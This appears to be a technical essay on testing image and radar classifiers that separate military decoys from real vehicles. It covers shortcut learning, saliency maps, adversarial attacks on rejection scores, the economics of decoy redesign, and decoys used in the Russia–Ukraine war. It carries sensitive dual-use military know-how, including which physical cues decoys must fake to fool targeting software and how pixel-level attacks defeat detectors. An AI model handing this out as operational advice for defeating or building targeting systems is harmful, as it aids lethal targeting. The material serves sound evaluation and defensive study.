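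Other differences favour the military classifier. A fake finger usually has to fool only one sensor, while an army can examine a suspected tank by radar, in infrared and in visible light. Fake fingers are also small and cheap, and an attacker can make another in an afternoon. A decoy that has to reproduce a tank's heat and radar echo costs far more to revise. Nobody has measured how these advantages compare with the disadvantage of distance.

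### A test protocol

The face and fingerprint studies have already tried out most of the precautions that a decoy test needs.

1. **Fix the types before training.** The testers list every decoy and confuser, group near-copies together, and record which groups they will hold back. At least one workshop or material should be entirely absent from training. They divide the real targets by individual vehicle and by location.
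2. **Keep the held-out types away from every decision.** That includes the choice between two versions of a network. In *On the Effectiveness of Vision Transformers for Zero-shot Face Anti-Spoofing* (2020), the held-out kind is missing from the development set as well as the training set. *Learning One Class Representations for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2020) sets aside 5% of the training data for choosing the model.
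3. **Set the threshold without the test types, then freeze it.** Validation images of real targets are enough for this. *DINO-VPT* (2026) instead takes the threshold at which the two error rates are equal on its evaluation set. An operator could not do this in the field, since it requires labelled examples of the opponent's new decoys.
4. **Let someone else run the test, once.** The University of Cagliari keeps the LivDet 2025 test data offline and does not share it. If developers see the results and adjust the classifier, they need new held-out types for the next test.
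5. **Report every type.** The results should give the number of types, the false-acceptance rate for each, the average and the worst. *Optimizing DINOv2 with Registers for Face Anti-Spoofing* (2025) already defines its error on fakes as the rate for the worst kind, which suits a contest in which the opponent picks the design.
6. **Put the losses of real targets beside them.** These have to come from the same threshold, sensor and conditions as the decoy results. *Look Locally Infer Globally* (2020) reports the share of fakes caught at a fixed 2% rate of false alarms on real faces, which makes methods comparable. A military test should also give the loss for each kind of target and setting, because a classifier that loses 5% of tanks overall may lose most of those under netting.
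7. **Repeat the test without the decoy training.** The same network, trained on the same targets but no decoys, shows how much of the rejection the decoy examples actually produced.

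## Which cues the trained models use

Retraining a network without decoys shows how much the decoy examples helped, but not what the network learned from them. It might reject an inflatable tank because fabric warms faster than armour, or because every inflatable in training stood on the same lawn. It would score well on more pictures from that lawn in either case, so testing on them would not show which cue it uses.

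A classifier really distinguishes vehicles from decoys if it relies on features that a working vehicle must have, and continues to do so when incidental features change. Developers can test this in two ways. If they move a real tank from grass to tarmac, the classifier should still label it "target". If they put a decoy in the tank's original spot on the grass, under the same light and with the same camera, the label should change to "not a target". A classifier that relies on the grass fails both tests.

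The features must also be ones that the decoy lacks. A network that relies on the turret uses the right part of the image but still accepts an inflatable decoy that has a turret.

A classifier may learn a shortcut instead of learning to tell targets from non-targets. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard tests but fail under harder conditions. In their toy example, a network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network could classify these images equally well by shape, number of white pixels or position. It learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters moved the shapes. Test images with the shapes in their original positions could not have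 revealed that the network relied on position.

Larger datasets don't reliably solve the problem, because they usually contain shortcuts too. According to Geirhos and colleagues, the standard cross-entropy loss adds to the problem by encouraging a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. For the inflatables, that predictor could be the lawn.

### The ground around the vehicle

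The best-documented shortcut in target recognition is relying on the grass in MSTAR images. Shaya credits Schumacher and colleagues with showing in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods scored well by using ground that was identical in the training and test images.

In his own experiment, Shaya blanked out a square around each vehicle, trained a network on what remained, and tested it on images blanked in the same way. On MSTAR, the largest square in his main test left only a frame 16 pixels wide around the edge of the chip. He used the same size of square for every vehicle in a dataset so that the square could not reveal the vehicle's size. He also did the reverse, keeping only a square around the vehicle. The table gives the share of vehicles each network named correctly.

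| Test images | Whole chip | Ground only | Square around vehicle only | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

The 73.3% shows that the ground contains enough information to name most of the vehicles, but Shaya trained a separate network for each kind of input, so it doesn't show that a network trained on whole chips uses that information. The last row is better evidence that it does. In new scenes, the network trained on whole chips did eight points worse than the one trained on squares around the vehicles. If it had ignored the ground, removing the ground should have made little difference.

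Even the squares include some of the ground around the vehicle. On ATRNet-STAR they are 80 pixels wide, while the typical box around a vehicle is 45 pixels wide, so about two-thirds of each square lies outside the box. The second network may therefore have used some of the ground as well.

A network pretrained on many radar images can still identify vehicles from the ground in the image. Shaya tested SARATR-X, which its developers pretrained on about 180,000 radar images. From the ground alone, it correctly named 79.2% of MSTAR vehicles, about six points more than the network pretrained on ordinary photographs. The two networks did equally well on whole chips, so standard accuracy figures would not have revealed the difference. Shaya suggests that pretraining on radar images may teach a network to model terrain well, but he did not test this.

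### Dividing the score among vehicle, shadow and ground

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured how much networks trained on whole chips rely on the vehicle, its radar shadow and the surrounding clutter. They divided the network's logit for the correct name among these three parts of the image using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it.

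Suppose an image has two regions, the vehicle and the ground. The logit is 0 when noise replaces the whole image, 5 with only the vehicle visible, 2 with only the ground visible, and 10 with both. The vehicle adds 5 if it comes first and 8 if it comes after the ground, an average of 6.5. The ground adds 2 if it comes first and 5 if it comes after the vehicle, an average of 3.5. The vehicle gets 65% of the credit and the ground 35%.

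Across eight networks, clutter accounted for 27% to 50% of the contribution to classification on MSTAR. In one small network, A-ConvNet, the vehicle's own contribution was negative for the four vehicle types with the weakest contrast against the ground, so replacing the vehicle with noise tended to raise the network's confidence in the correct class.

To find the cause, Li and colleagues measured the signal-to-clutter ratio, which compares the average brightness of the vehicle with that of the ground. In the training images it ranges from 9.3 decibels for the BTR-70 to 16.7 for the ZSU-23-4, and the ten types rank in almost the same order in the test images. A network can therefore narrow down the type from this contrast alone. To remove the cue, they randomly rescaled the brightness of the ground so that the ratio fell between 11 and 14 decibels for every type.

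| Network | Clutter's share before | Clutter's share after | Test accuracy before | Test accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-ConvNet | 36% | 7% | 95.7% | 90.3% |
| AM-CNN | 27% | 11% | 97.2% | 90.5% |
| ResNet50 | 38% | 36% | 98.0% | 93.3% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 50% | 45% | 98.2% | 95.2% |

The two small networks largely stopped using the clutter, but the two large ones hardly changed. Rescaling leaves the texture of the ground intact, and Li and colleagues conclude that large networks can memorise it. So removing one shortcut may leave a network with another. Using the ground could raise accuracy on the original test, so the lower test accuracy doesn't mean that the change made the networks worse at recognising vehicles.

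The contrast also depends partly on the vehicle. The software that converted the radar data into pictures rescales brightness, so a vehicle with a strong echo can make the grass around it look darker. Some of the effect attributed to clutter may therefore come from the vehicle. Shaya's experiment avoids this problem because he set the brightness of each blanked image from its visible pixels only, and the classifier still identified 73% of the vehicles from the ground.

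### Hiding parts of the image

A more direct method is to hide part of each test image from a trained network. In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, Belloni, Aouf and colleagues blacked out the vehicle, the shadow or the clutter (the surrounding grass) in MSTAR images. According to Shaya's account of their results, hiding the vehicle lowered accuracy from 98% to 27%, and hiding the clutter lowered it nearly as much, to 33%.

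Those falls probably exaggerate how much the network relied on each region. A vehicle cut out against solid black is unlike anything in the training set, and the network may fail partly because of the strange edge. Shaya also cites a 2018 study by Heiligers and Huizing that reached 97.2% with the vehicle alone. The vehicle region evidently contains enough information for identification, but Belloni and colleagues' network, trained on whole chips, did not identify vehicles reliably from that region alone.

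They also mapped which parts of the vehicle mattered by turning all the vehicles to face the same way, moving a small black square across the images 5 pixels at a time, and recording accuracy at each position. The important areas varied with the vehicle's type and direction, but the top and the side facing the radar mattered strongly. This is reassuring for telling a T-62 from a T-72, but it is much weaker evidence about decoys, because the experiment contained none and a decoy might imitate the echo from exactly those areas.

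van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, hid parts of ordinary photographs of 18 kinds of military vehicle. CLIP is a family of models that learn from pictures and their captions and can name objects without further training. In one version, accuracy was 81% on clear photographs. With grey bars over about 80% of the image it was still around 59%, but with the same share covered by simulated rain it fell to about 21%. Rain breaks up fine detail everywhere, whereas the gaps between bars leave whole strips intact.

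Both the bars and the rain covered the surroundings as well as the vehicle, so the test measures robustness but can't show which of the two the model used. Van Woerden and colleagues also trained a new final layer on 16 images of each vehicle, which raised accuracy on clear photographs from 55.6% to 84.0%. But with simulated snow over 30% of the image, the retrained model scored 43.1% and the original 49.1%. They ran each evaluation only once, so the six-point difference is somewhat uncertain, but the new layer had apparently come to rely on details that were useful only in clear pictures. A team training on a few photographs of captured decoys could easily get a similar result.

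### Heat maps and the harpoon

Heat maps colour the parts of an image that contributed most to a decision. Grad-CAM, a common method, calculates them from the network's internal features and how strongly the score for a class depends on each one. RISE works without access to the network's internals, by hiding random parts of the image many times and highlighting the areas that tend to be visible when the score is high.

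*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), by the German sensor manufacturer Hensoldt and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, uses a whaling ship to illustrate a scenario that shows both the appeal and the limits of saliency maps. In the scenario, a submarine officer's software cannot determine whether a boat is civilian or military. Hensoldt and Fraunhofer IOSB trained a classifier on the 20 best-represented ship classes in a naval reference database, then gave it a photograph of a whaling ship. It assigned 28% to "training ship", which they treat as more or less civilian, and 20% to "patrol boat". The RISE saliency map for "patrol boat" highlighted the harpoon on the bow, and the map for "training ship" highlighted the rigging. The officer in the scenario zooms in, recognises the harpoon and concludes that the boat is a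 fishing vessel.

The explanation is plausible because a harpoon gun looks somewhat like a small naval gun. But Hensoldt and Fraunhofer IOSB chose the photograph specially and report no test with the harpoon removed. One could test whether the harpoon raised the score by painting it out and checking whether the 20% fell, and whether the effect is general by adding harpoons to photographs of other fishing boats. The two percentages also leave 52% for the other 18 classes, and without knowing how many of those were military, one can't say whether the classifier favoured military classes overall.

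Heat maps can also lead to contradictory conclusions about networks trained on the same data. Shaya reports that Heiligers and Huizing used Grad-CAM on an MSTAR network and found that it relied on clutter for six of the ten vehicle types. *Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP* (2022) applied Grad-CAM and two other methods to MSTAR and reports that its network relied on the target rather than the clutter. The networks may have relied on different cues, or only the heat maps may have differed. It is hard to tell which without changing the images and measuring the effect.

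A heat map shows where a cue is but not what it is. If the map for an inflatable tank highlights the hull, the network may be using the hull's shape, a seam, the shade of the paint or the lack of mud. Only some of those cues would still identify a decoy made by another workshop. In van Woerden and colleagues' photographs, the highlighted area moved from the vehicle towards the background as simulated rain increased. The model might have been using the background, or it might just have stopped recognising anything.

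### Shortcuts in decoy images

None of these experiments used decoys, so nobody can say from them which shortcuts a decoy classifier would learn. The way teams are likely to collect images does suggest some candidates:

| Cue | Why it may separate the training images | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| No track marks | Tanks drive into position, while crews carry decoys there | A real tank on tarmac, or a decoy beside old tracks |
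| Even temperature | Decoys have no engine | A real tank that has stood cold all night |
| Clean surfaces | Crews photograph decoys fresh from storage | A newly delivered tank, or a decoy after a month outdoors |
| Repeated sites | A team photographs its few decoys on one or two ranges | A real tank on the same range |
| Camera or source | Decoy pictures come from brochures, tank pictures from drones | Any decoy that a drone films |

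Artefacts from rendering or image editing belong on the same list.

A shortcut based on temperature can closely resemble a real difference between objects. Temperature recorded over a full day would reveal something about an object's mass, but a single frame may show only that the engine is off.

The camera cue may be the easiest to overlook, because people ignore differences in sharpness or compression in pictures. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise each hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and used how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions. A decoy classifier could likewise learn to tell brochure photos from drone images and use how common decoys are in each.

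Developers can check for site and camera cues with Shaya's method. They blank out the object in every image and train a network to classify what remains as "real" or "decoy". If the network does much better than chance, the surroundings or the source of the image predict the label. A good score would give developers a reason to test whether the working classifier uses those cues, but it would not prove that it does.

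### Track marks, a worked example

Suppose 95% of the real vehicles in a dataset have track marks beside them, and 5% of the decoys do. With 1,000 of each, a model that uses only the marks accepts 950 real vehicles and rejects 950 decoys, so its accuracy is 95%. But it accepts all 50 decoys that have marks, because it cannot distinguish them from real vehicles with marks.

A second model uses a real physical difference, such as signs of heavy armour, instead of the marks. This cue gives the right answer 90% of the time, and the model ranks second on the ordinary test.

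With these numbers, a network that learns both cues is not necessarily safer than one that reads only the marks. Suppose the two cues are independent within each group. Marks are 19 times as common beside real vehicles as beside decoys, and signs of armour are 9 times as common on real vehicles as on decoys. For a decoy with marks and no signs of armour, the odds are 19 to 9 in favour of a real vehicle, a probability of 68%, so with a threshold of 50% the combined model accepts it. The combined model makes exactly the same decisions as the model that reads only the marks, even though the armour cue it has learned is informative.

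The crossed test exposes this. Testers collect equal numbers of images of real targets with marks, real targets without marks, decoys with marks, and decoys without marks, then report the accuracy for each group.

| Model | Real, marks | Real, no marks | Decoy, marks | Decoy, no marks | Ordinary test | Crossed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 95% | 50% |
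| Armour only | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Both, threshold 50% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 95% | 50% |
| Both, threshold 90% | 90% | 0% | 90% | 100% | 92.5% | 70% |

The last row shows that what the combined model learned about armour is usable. With a stricter threshold, the model rejects most decoys with marks, but it also rejects a tenth of the real vehicles with marks. It still rejects all real vehicles without marks.

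On a test range, the team can photograph each object before and after a vehicle drives past it, which changes the marks and little else. Editing marks into photographs is easier but may leave other traces, so the team should edit images in all four groups. If neither is possible, the team can separately report results for the 50 decoys with marks and 50 real vehicles without marks in the original data. This requires no new images and would reveal the problem, though less precisely.

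### A shortcut the enemy hasn't noticed

The marks may still be useful. The classifier rejects 95% of decoys as long as the opponent doesn't know that it relies on them, and few alternatives may do as well. The opponent may be slow to learn why its decoys fail, and a cue can be worth using for a month even if it has no deep connection to armour.

But a shortcut can stop working even if the opponent never discovers it. Vehicles leave no marks on frozen ground or tarmac, so a classifier that relies on those marks would reject nearly every tank there. In Shaya's experiment, changing the scene was enough to make the ground mislead the network instead of helping it. A decoy crew might also drive a lorry around its decoys to convince human observers, and the marks would defeat the classifier without the crew knowing that it exists.

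With equal numbers of tanks and decoys, the marks-only model is more accurate than the armour-only model only while fewer than 15% of decoys have marks. At 50%, its accuracy falls to 72.5%. The developers would not see this drop on their old test set, where the model would still score 95%.

The reply is strongest when the developers know what the shortcut is. They can then keep track marks as a separate signal, which an analyst can ignore on hard ground. When troops later identify decoys, the developers can also record how many had marks beside them. If the network has learned the cue without anyone noticing, nobody will know when to stop trusting it.

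## When decoys are redesigned after training

An opponent who works out which cue a classifier uses to recognize decoys can remove it from the next batch. The developers can retrain on the new batch, and the opponent can then change the decoys again. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) ran an early version of this cycle in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, using pictures instead of decoys.

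### Fifteen networks and a class for fakes

A search program attacked two networks, one that reads handwritten digits and a larger one that names the thousand kinds of object in ImageNet. It altered pictures at random, kept those that raised the network's confidence in any class, and altered them again. The pictures came from small pattern-drawing programs that tend to produce symmetry and repetition. After 200 generations of search, the digit network's median confidence that a picture showed a particular digit was 99.99%, although people could see no digits in the pictures.

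Nguyen and colleagues then tried a reject class:

1. Add the pictures that fooled the network to the training set, all under one new label.
2. Train a new network on the enlarged set.
3. Search again for pictures that fool the new network.
4. Add those under the same label and repeat.

This failed for digits. Each new network learned to recognise the earlier fooling pictures, but the search found new ones that it accepted. *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015) lists the median confidence for fifteen successive networks. It was 72.5% for the fourth, 76.1% for the seventh and above 97% for all the others. For the last network it was 99.2%, even though fooling pictures by then made up about a quarter of the training set. The error rate on real digits hardly changed, at 0.94% for the first network and 0.95% for the last. Tests using only real digits and earlier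 fooling pictures would therefore have missed the problem.

On ImageNet, one round of retraining cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the pattern programs' output is easier to tell from photographs than from digits. Such programs can imitate a digit's few strokes on a plain background fairly well, but they can't easily reproduce a photograph's texture and shading. To check what the retrained network had learned, the researchers tested it on 70 recognisable pictures that visitors to a website had bred with the same kind of program. It labelled 45 of them as fooling pictures, despite never having seen any like them, so it had learned something general about the programs' style.

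The retrained ImageNet network had learned to recognise fooling pictures made by one method, and the opponent had no other. This protects well as long as the opponent can't change methods. Nguyen and colleagues had also fooled the original network by adjusting pixels directly, but they report no attempt to do this to the retrained one, and they stopped after one round. The 11.7% is also a median over a thousand classes, whereas a decoy maker needs only one design that works. Successful retraining required about seven times as many fooling pictures as there were photographs in a typical class, and with equal numbers it did not prevent fooling.

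### Attacks on rejection scores

Searching by random alteration is slow. Experimenters who have the network's weights can calculate how each pixel affects the rejection score, shift every pixel slightly in the direction that makes rejection less likely, and repeat. A common limit on the shift is 8/255 of the brightness range, or about 3%, a change people barely notice.

Small changes in brightness add up because a chip has so many pixels. Suppose a chip has 128 by 128 pixels, and changing any one of them across its full brightness range would move the tank logit by 0.01. Shifting all 16,384 pixels by 3% of that range, each in the direction that raises the logit, adds about 5 to it. The bulldozer from the earlier example, whose largest logit was 2, would then clear a cut-off of 5.

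*Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues, 2023) tested the largest-logit score on photographs from 20 known and 180 unknown classes. Its AUROC was 83% on unaltered images. Altering the unknown images in one step lowered it to 12%, and altering them in many steps to 1%, so nearly every unknown object scored as more familiar than nearly every known one. The reverse attack, which makes known objects look unfamiliar, lowered the AUROC to 34% in one step and 6% in many. This attack is somewhat harder because the attacker may have to lower the logits of many classes, while making an unknown object look familiar can require raising only one. The experiment covered one type of network and one division of the classes into known and unknown.

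### Do defences trained on hard outliers hold?

Developers can include such attacks in training. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) introduced ALOE, which trains on altered outliers with essentially the same loss that Inkawhich and colleagues used for radar images. The paper reported that ALOE substantially improved robustness. *Open-set Adversarial Defense* (2020) proposed a different method, OSAD, for rejecting unknown objects even in altered images.

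*Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) retested ALOE and OSAD with stronger attacks. ALOE's original tests on small photographs had allowed shifts of only 1/255, and OSAD's had attacked the classifier instead of the rejection score. The table gives the AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the known classes, eight other collections as unknowns, and shifts of up to 8/255.

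| Method | No attack | Unknown images altered | Known and unknown altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large network, distance from class averages | 99.5% | 49.5% | 0.0% |
| Large network, OpenMax | 98.4% | 29.1% | 0.4% |
| OSAD, softmax threshold | 69.8% | 40.7% | 15.4% |
| ALOE, softmax threshold | 84.3% | 53.8% | 28.7% |
| ATD, their own method | 94.3% | 86.2% | 69.3% |

The middle column is closest to the decoy problem because its targets are unaltered. The method that did best without an attack fell to chance there, and ALOE scored barely above chance. ATD did much better. It starts with a network already trained to resist altered images, then trains a second network to separate known objects from both real outliers and outliers produced by a generator.

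A later comparison in *RODEO* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2025) casts some doubt on ATD's results. When the known and unknown classes both came from CIFAR-10, and so resembled each other more, ATD's AUROC was 49.0% without an attack and 32.4% under attack, while RODEO's was 79.6% and 62.7%. RODEO trains a reject class on outliers that a diffusion model makes by altering the known images, for example by turning a photograph of a screw into one of a nail or a broken screw. Training also includes attacks on both the original and altered images.

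Mirzaei and colleagues also kept the training method fixed and changed only the outliers. These are averages over six collections, with both known and unknown images under attack:

| Outliers in training | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 54.8% | 7.1% |
| Pictures from Du and colleagues' generator | 62.4% | 22.7% |
| ImageNet photographs | 76.6% | 36.5% |
| RODEO's altered images | 85.1% | 65.6% |

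Training on outliers close to the known classes helped much more under attack than without one. RODEO's lead over training on ordinary photographs grew from 8.5 points to 29. For a military team, this favours training on good imitations of the target over miscellaneous objects. But RODEO did poorly on photographs of manufactured parts, where defective items differ from good ones only in detail, as a good decoy may differ from a tank. Its AUROC on those photographs was 61.5% without an attack and 14.9% under attack.

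Robustness also lowers performance somewhat when there is no attack. Over eleven collections, Mirzaei and colleagues report that their method averaged 83.7% without an attack and 63.5% with one. The competing method that did best without an attack scored 90.1%, but fell to 3.7% under attack.

A short proof shows why variety in the training decoys matters. In it, the targets are clustered at one point and every decoy is at a distance of 4 from that point. If all the training decoys lie in one direction, the best boundary is a plane halfway between them and the targets, and the classifier always accepts a new decoy on the opposite side. With equal numbers of targets and such decoys, the error rate is 50%. If the training decoys surround the targets, the best boundary is a sphere of radius 2, which rejects a new decoy from any direction. But the proof fixes the distance at 4. A real decoy maker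 can spend more to make decoys closer to the targets, and the classifier would accept one at a distance of 1.5 because it is inside the sphere.

Work from 2026 has not solved this problem. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) presents a method that avoids retraining. It computes a rejection score for 25 noisy copies of each image, then combines the median score with how much the scores vary, since unfamiliar objects tend to have less stable scores. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes and an attack that changed pixel values in unknown images by up to 8/255, a softmax threshold had an AUROC of 3.8%, compared with 58.8% for the best version of the method. With changes of up to 2/255, the AUROCs were 57.8% and 81.0%. But the attack targeted the underlying score and did not account for the added noise.

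A detector's performance can depend heavily on what an attack targets. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues combined OSAD with OpenMax, the combination's AUROC was 81.3% under an attack on the classifier and 54.4% under an attack on the rejection score. *TriScore* (2026) tested another detector with ten attacks on each of four networks. That detector's average AUROC was at least 62% on every network, while every competing method fell below 62% on at least one. But those attacks also targeted the classifier and did not take the detector into account.

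### From pixels to plywood

A decoy maker can't set individual pixels. The decoy has to work from directions and distances its maker doesn't choose, in changing light and weather, and despite sensor noise. The maker also rarely has the classifier's weights. *SAIPAS* (2025), which simulates physical changes that make radar software misidentify vehicles, assumes that the attacker knows the radar's specifications and, in its main version, everything about the classifier. Unlike earlier work, it doesn't assume that the attacker knows the viewing angle. An army at war might know the radar reasonably well but very little about the classifier.

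A classifier is harder to fool when the attacker has no access to it. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested ATD on unknown images altered to fool seven other networks, its AUROC stayed between 91.4% and 94.0%, compared with 86.2% when they attacked ATD directly. These transferred attacks used only one step, so stronger ones might lower the AUROC further. Keeping a classifier secret also does not protect it completely. About a fifth of the pictures that Nguyen and colleagues evolved against one ImageNet network received the same wrong label from a network of a different design.

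The AUROCs of 1% and 4% are therefore weak evidence of how often a plywood launcher would pass. In another respect, though, digital attacks understate the problem, because they limit the change to a few per cent of brightness to keep the object recognisably the same, whereas a decoy maker can change the shape, material and whole setting.

The lesson about testing applies to decoys better than the numbers do. A method's rank on unaltered images was a poor predictor of its rank under attack, and defences that did well in their original tests did much worse under stronger attacks. A high score on held-out decoys may likewise be a poor predictor of performance against redesigned ones.

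### What a decoy maker can observe

RBC-Ukraine's *Ukrainian Armed Forces' equipment allegedly destroyed by Russians*, a summary of a CNN report, describes how the Ukrainian company Metinvest judges the decoys it makes. A design succeeds if the enemy destroys it soon, and the designers rework it if it stands in view for too long. Soldiers return the wreckage after a strike, and the company said that hundreds of its decoys had been destroyed. Its early models were fairly crude, and its range has since become large and varied.

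This is a form of search against the opponent's whole system of people, software and sensors, and the designers need not know which of them a decoy has fooled. The signal is crude because a decoy may survive if a classifier or an analyst rejected it, if nobody looked, or if the enemy had no drone to spare. An early strike does not show that any software was involved. The account also comes from the producer, which has an interest in describing its products as successful.

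Even a crude signal can be useful when copies are cheap. Suppose the enemy destroys a good design within a week 60% of the time and a poor one 20% of the time. If the maker puts out five copies in separate places, the chance that all five survive the week is 33% for a poor design and 1% for a good one. RBC-Ukraine gives the price of a howitzer decoy as under $1,000, so five would cost less than $5,000. Any design would survive a week with few drones in the air, so the maker would have to compare designs deployed at the same time.

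### Accepted decoys per dollar

If the classifier accepts a share s of a design's images and each copy costs c, the number of accepted decoys that a maker can produce on a fixed budget is proportional to s/c. The best design for the maker may therefore be a cheaper one that the classifier accepts less often.

Suppose the maker has $1 million and a $1,000 decoy that an untrained classifier always accepts, which gives 1,000 accepted decoys. The developers then train the classifier to reject 95% of them, so only 50 still get through. What the training has achieved depends on the alternatives:

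| Design after the classifier's training | Price | Share accepted | Accepted decoys for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | $1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| New paint and seams | $1,100 | 100% | 909 |
| Convincing heat and movement | $20,000 | 100% | 50 |

If new paint is enough to fool the classifier, the training achieves almost nothing once the decoys are repainted. If only the $20,000 decoy works, the classifier still accepts every copy of it, but the training has cut the number of accepted decoys by 95%. A test that reported only the share of decoys accepted would show 100% for both redesigns.

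Training therefore has a lasting effect only if it lowers the largest s/c over all the designs that the opponent could build. That requires cues that are expensive to copy:

| What gives the decoy away | What a copy needs | How long the cue is likely to last |
|---|---|---|
| Paint, seams, clean surfaces | A change in finish | Until the next batch |
| No track marks | A vehicle that drives past | Until the crew thinks of it |
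| No engine heat | Heat in the right places, and power for as long as the decoy stands | Longer, but a parked tank is cold too |
| No effect of weight on soft soil | Tens of tonnes, or a good imitation of their effect | Long, but the cue is absent on tarmac |
| No movement | A chassis, a motor and someone to control it | Long, but real tanks often stand still |
| No radio or radar emissions | A transmitter that behaves like the real one | Long for an air-defence radar, of little use for a silent lorry |

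The last column is a judgement, since nobody has published measurements of how long such cues survive. It also assumes that the classifier checks each property correctly. A network that accepts any warm patch near the rear of a vehicle has learned a cue that is easy to fake, even though real engine heat is hard to reproduce over a full day. Sanders described a surrogate part that followed the temperature of thick metal plate through a day and night, which shows that even a property that seems difficult to imitate can be imitated well.

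A $20,000 decoy would still be much cheaper than a howitzer, which costs several million dollars, so expensive cues are more likely to reduce the number of decoys than to end their use. A $20,000 decoy that absorbs a million-dollar missile is a bargain for its owner, but one that absorbs a $500 drone is worth its price only if it also saves a real gun.

### Who can change faster?

Let M be the time from when the old decoys stop working until a new design reaches the field. Let R be the time the other side then needs to discover the new design, collect and label images, retrain the classifier, and test and install the new version. If the two sides keep taking turns, decoys work for a fraction R/(R + M) of the time.

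If redesigning a decoy takes 14 days and retraining the classifier takes 60, decoys work 81% of the time. Cutting the retraining time to 10 days lowers this to 42%. If the redesign takes 180 days because the new decoy must give off convincing heat, decoys work only 25% of the time, even with 60-day retraining. But if the maker has several finished designs in storage and can field the next one in two days, decoys work 83% of the time, even with 10-day retraining.

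There seem to be no public figures for how long a complete military retraining cycle takes. Computing is unlikely to be the slowest step, since Nguyen and colleagues' second ImageNet network took about ten days to train on a single graphics processor, and current hardware is much faster. Before retraining, someone has to establish that an object was a decoy, perhaps after firing a missile at it, and obtain images of it from different sides and in different weather. Testers then have to check that the new classifier still accepts real tanks, a step that could be skipped to save time but at the risk of missing targets.

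One retrained network can go to every drone or missile that can accept the update, at little extra cost for each, while every decoy needs its own new heater or motor. This favours the classifier's side in a long war with many decoys, but it matters less if the decoys are few or the weapons cannot receive updates.

### What the sensor leaves to copy

This account may overstate the model's role, because the sensor determines which cues are available. A decoy maker has to reproduce only what the sensor records. If the sensor records a vehicle in daylight at 25 pixels long, matching its shape and colour may be enough, and nothing the network learns will force the maker to pay for an engine. Retraining can't overcome the total-variation limit for that sensor.

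The fingerprint tests support this objection. In LivDet 2015, changing the scanner affected the best entry's results more than changing from familiar to new materials did. A thermal camera or a sharper radar could likewise make successful decoys more expensive than any number of training rounds could. This would also apply to designs nobody has thought of yet, provided they lack a real target's heat or radar echo.

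But better sensors don't remove the need for suitable training. In the track-mark example, a network with access to both the marks and signs of armour made the same decisions as one that used only the marks. An army could fit thermal cameras to all its drones, train on images in which only paint distinguishes tanks from decoys, and end up with a classifier that fails when the paint changes.

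## Telling decoys from real equipment in the Russia–Ukraine war

Ukrainian and Russian forces both use decoys, and both have drones with software that recognises targets, so the war should be the best available test of whether such software can tell decoys from real equipment. Many photographs and videos show the decoys, but there is much less evidence of how the software handles them, and most of it comes from governments, manufacturers and the units involved.

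### Decoys on both sides

The crudest decoys are wooden frames under canvas. According to Euromaidan Press's summary of a *Forbes* report, a copy of the BMP-1 infantry fighting vehicle built this way would probably not fool anyone close by but could mislead a distant reconnaissance drone. Ukraine also has copies of the German Leopard 2 tank made of solid wooden panels, which have to be moved by military lorry. In 2024, a Russian Lancet, a drone that dives into its target and explodes, destroyed a Leopard decoy in the Donetsk region.

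Inflatables are lighter and quicker to put up. The Czech firm InflaTech has supplied Ukraine with inflatable Leopard tanks. A Ukrainian drone filmed what looked like a group of Russian T-72s, but a closer look showed they were inflatable. Litnarovych's *How This 100-Year-Old War Trick Is Outsmarting Russian Drones in Ukraine* also mentions mock Starlink satellite terminals and inflatable fighter jets at Russia's northern airfields.

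Decoy makers have begun to copy heat and movement too. Litnarovych, citing a British forces broadcaster, writes that many decoys have built-in heat sources and look much like real vehicles through a thermal sensor, but he gives no measurements. Some inflatables have motorised turrets. The Kyiv company TEMERLAND is developing a remote-controlled decoy tank on a civilian lorry.

Ukrainian units also build copies of the Patriot, an American air-defence system, from painted wood, metal and parts of broken equipment. Two US Army officers describe the practice in an article for the US Military Academy's Modern War Institute. A team stays near each copy, moves the mock radar and launchers, and tends to them after a strike. This activity makes the Russians more confident that they hit a real system.

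Some Russian decoys protect a particular weapon nearby. In December 2026, Defense Express reported in *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* that Ukraine's 42nd Brigade had found a dummy of the Kozerog, a mobile launcher. The brigade's spokesman, Oleksii Falin, said that the real firing positions are often close to such dummies. After Russian artillery fires, Ukrainian drone crews search for the weapon and may find the dummy first. In another case, Russian troops disguised a damaged tank as the one that had fired, while the working tank stood in a nearby shelter, much better camouflaged.

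A classifier could correctly label the damaged vehicle "tank" and still send a drone to the wrong place.

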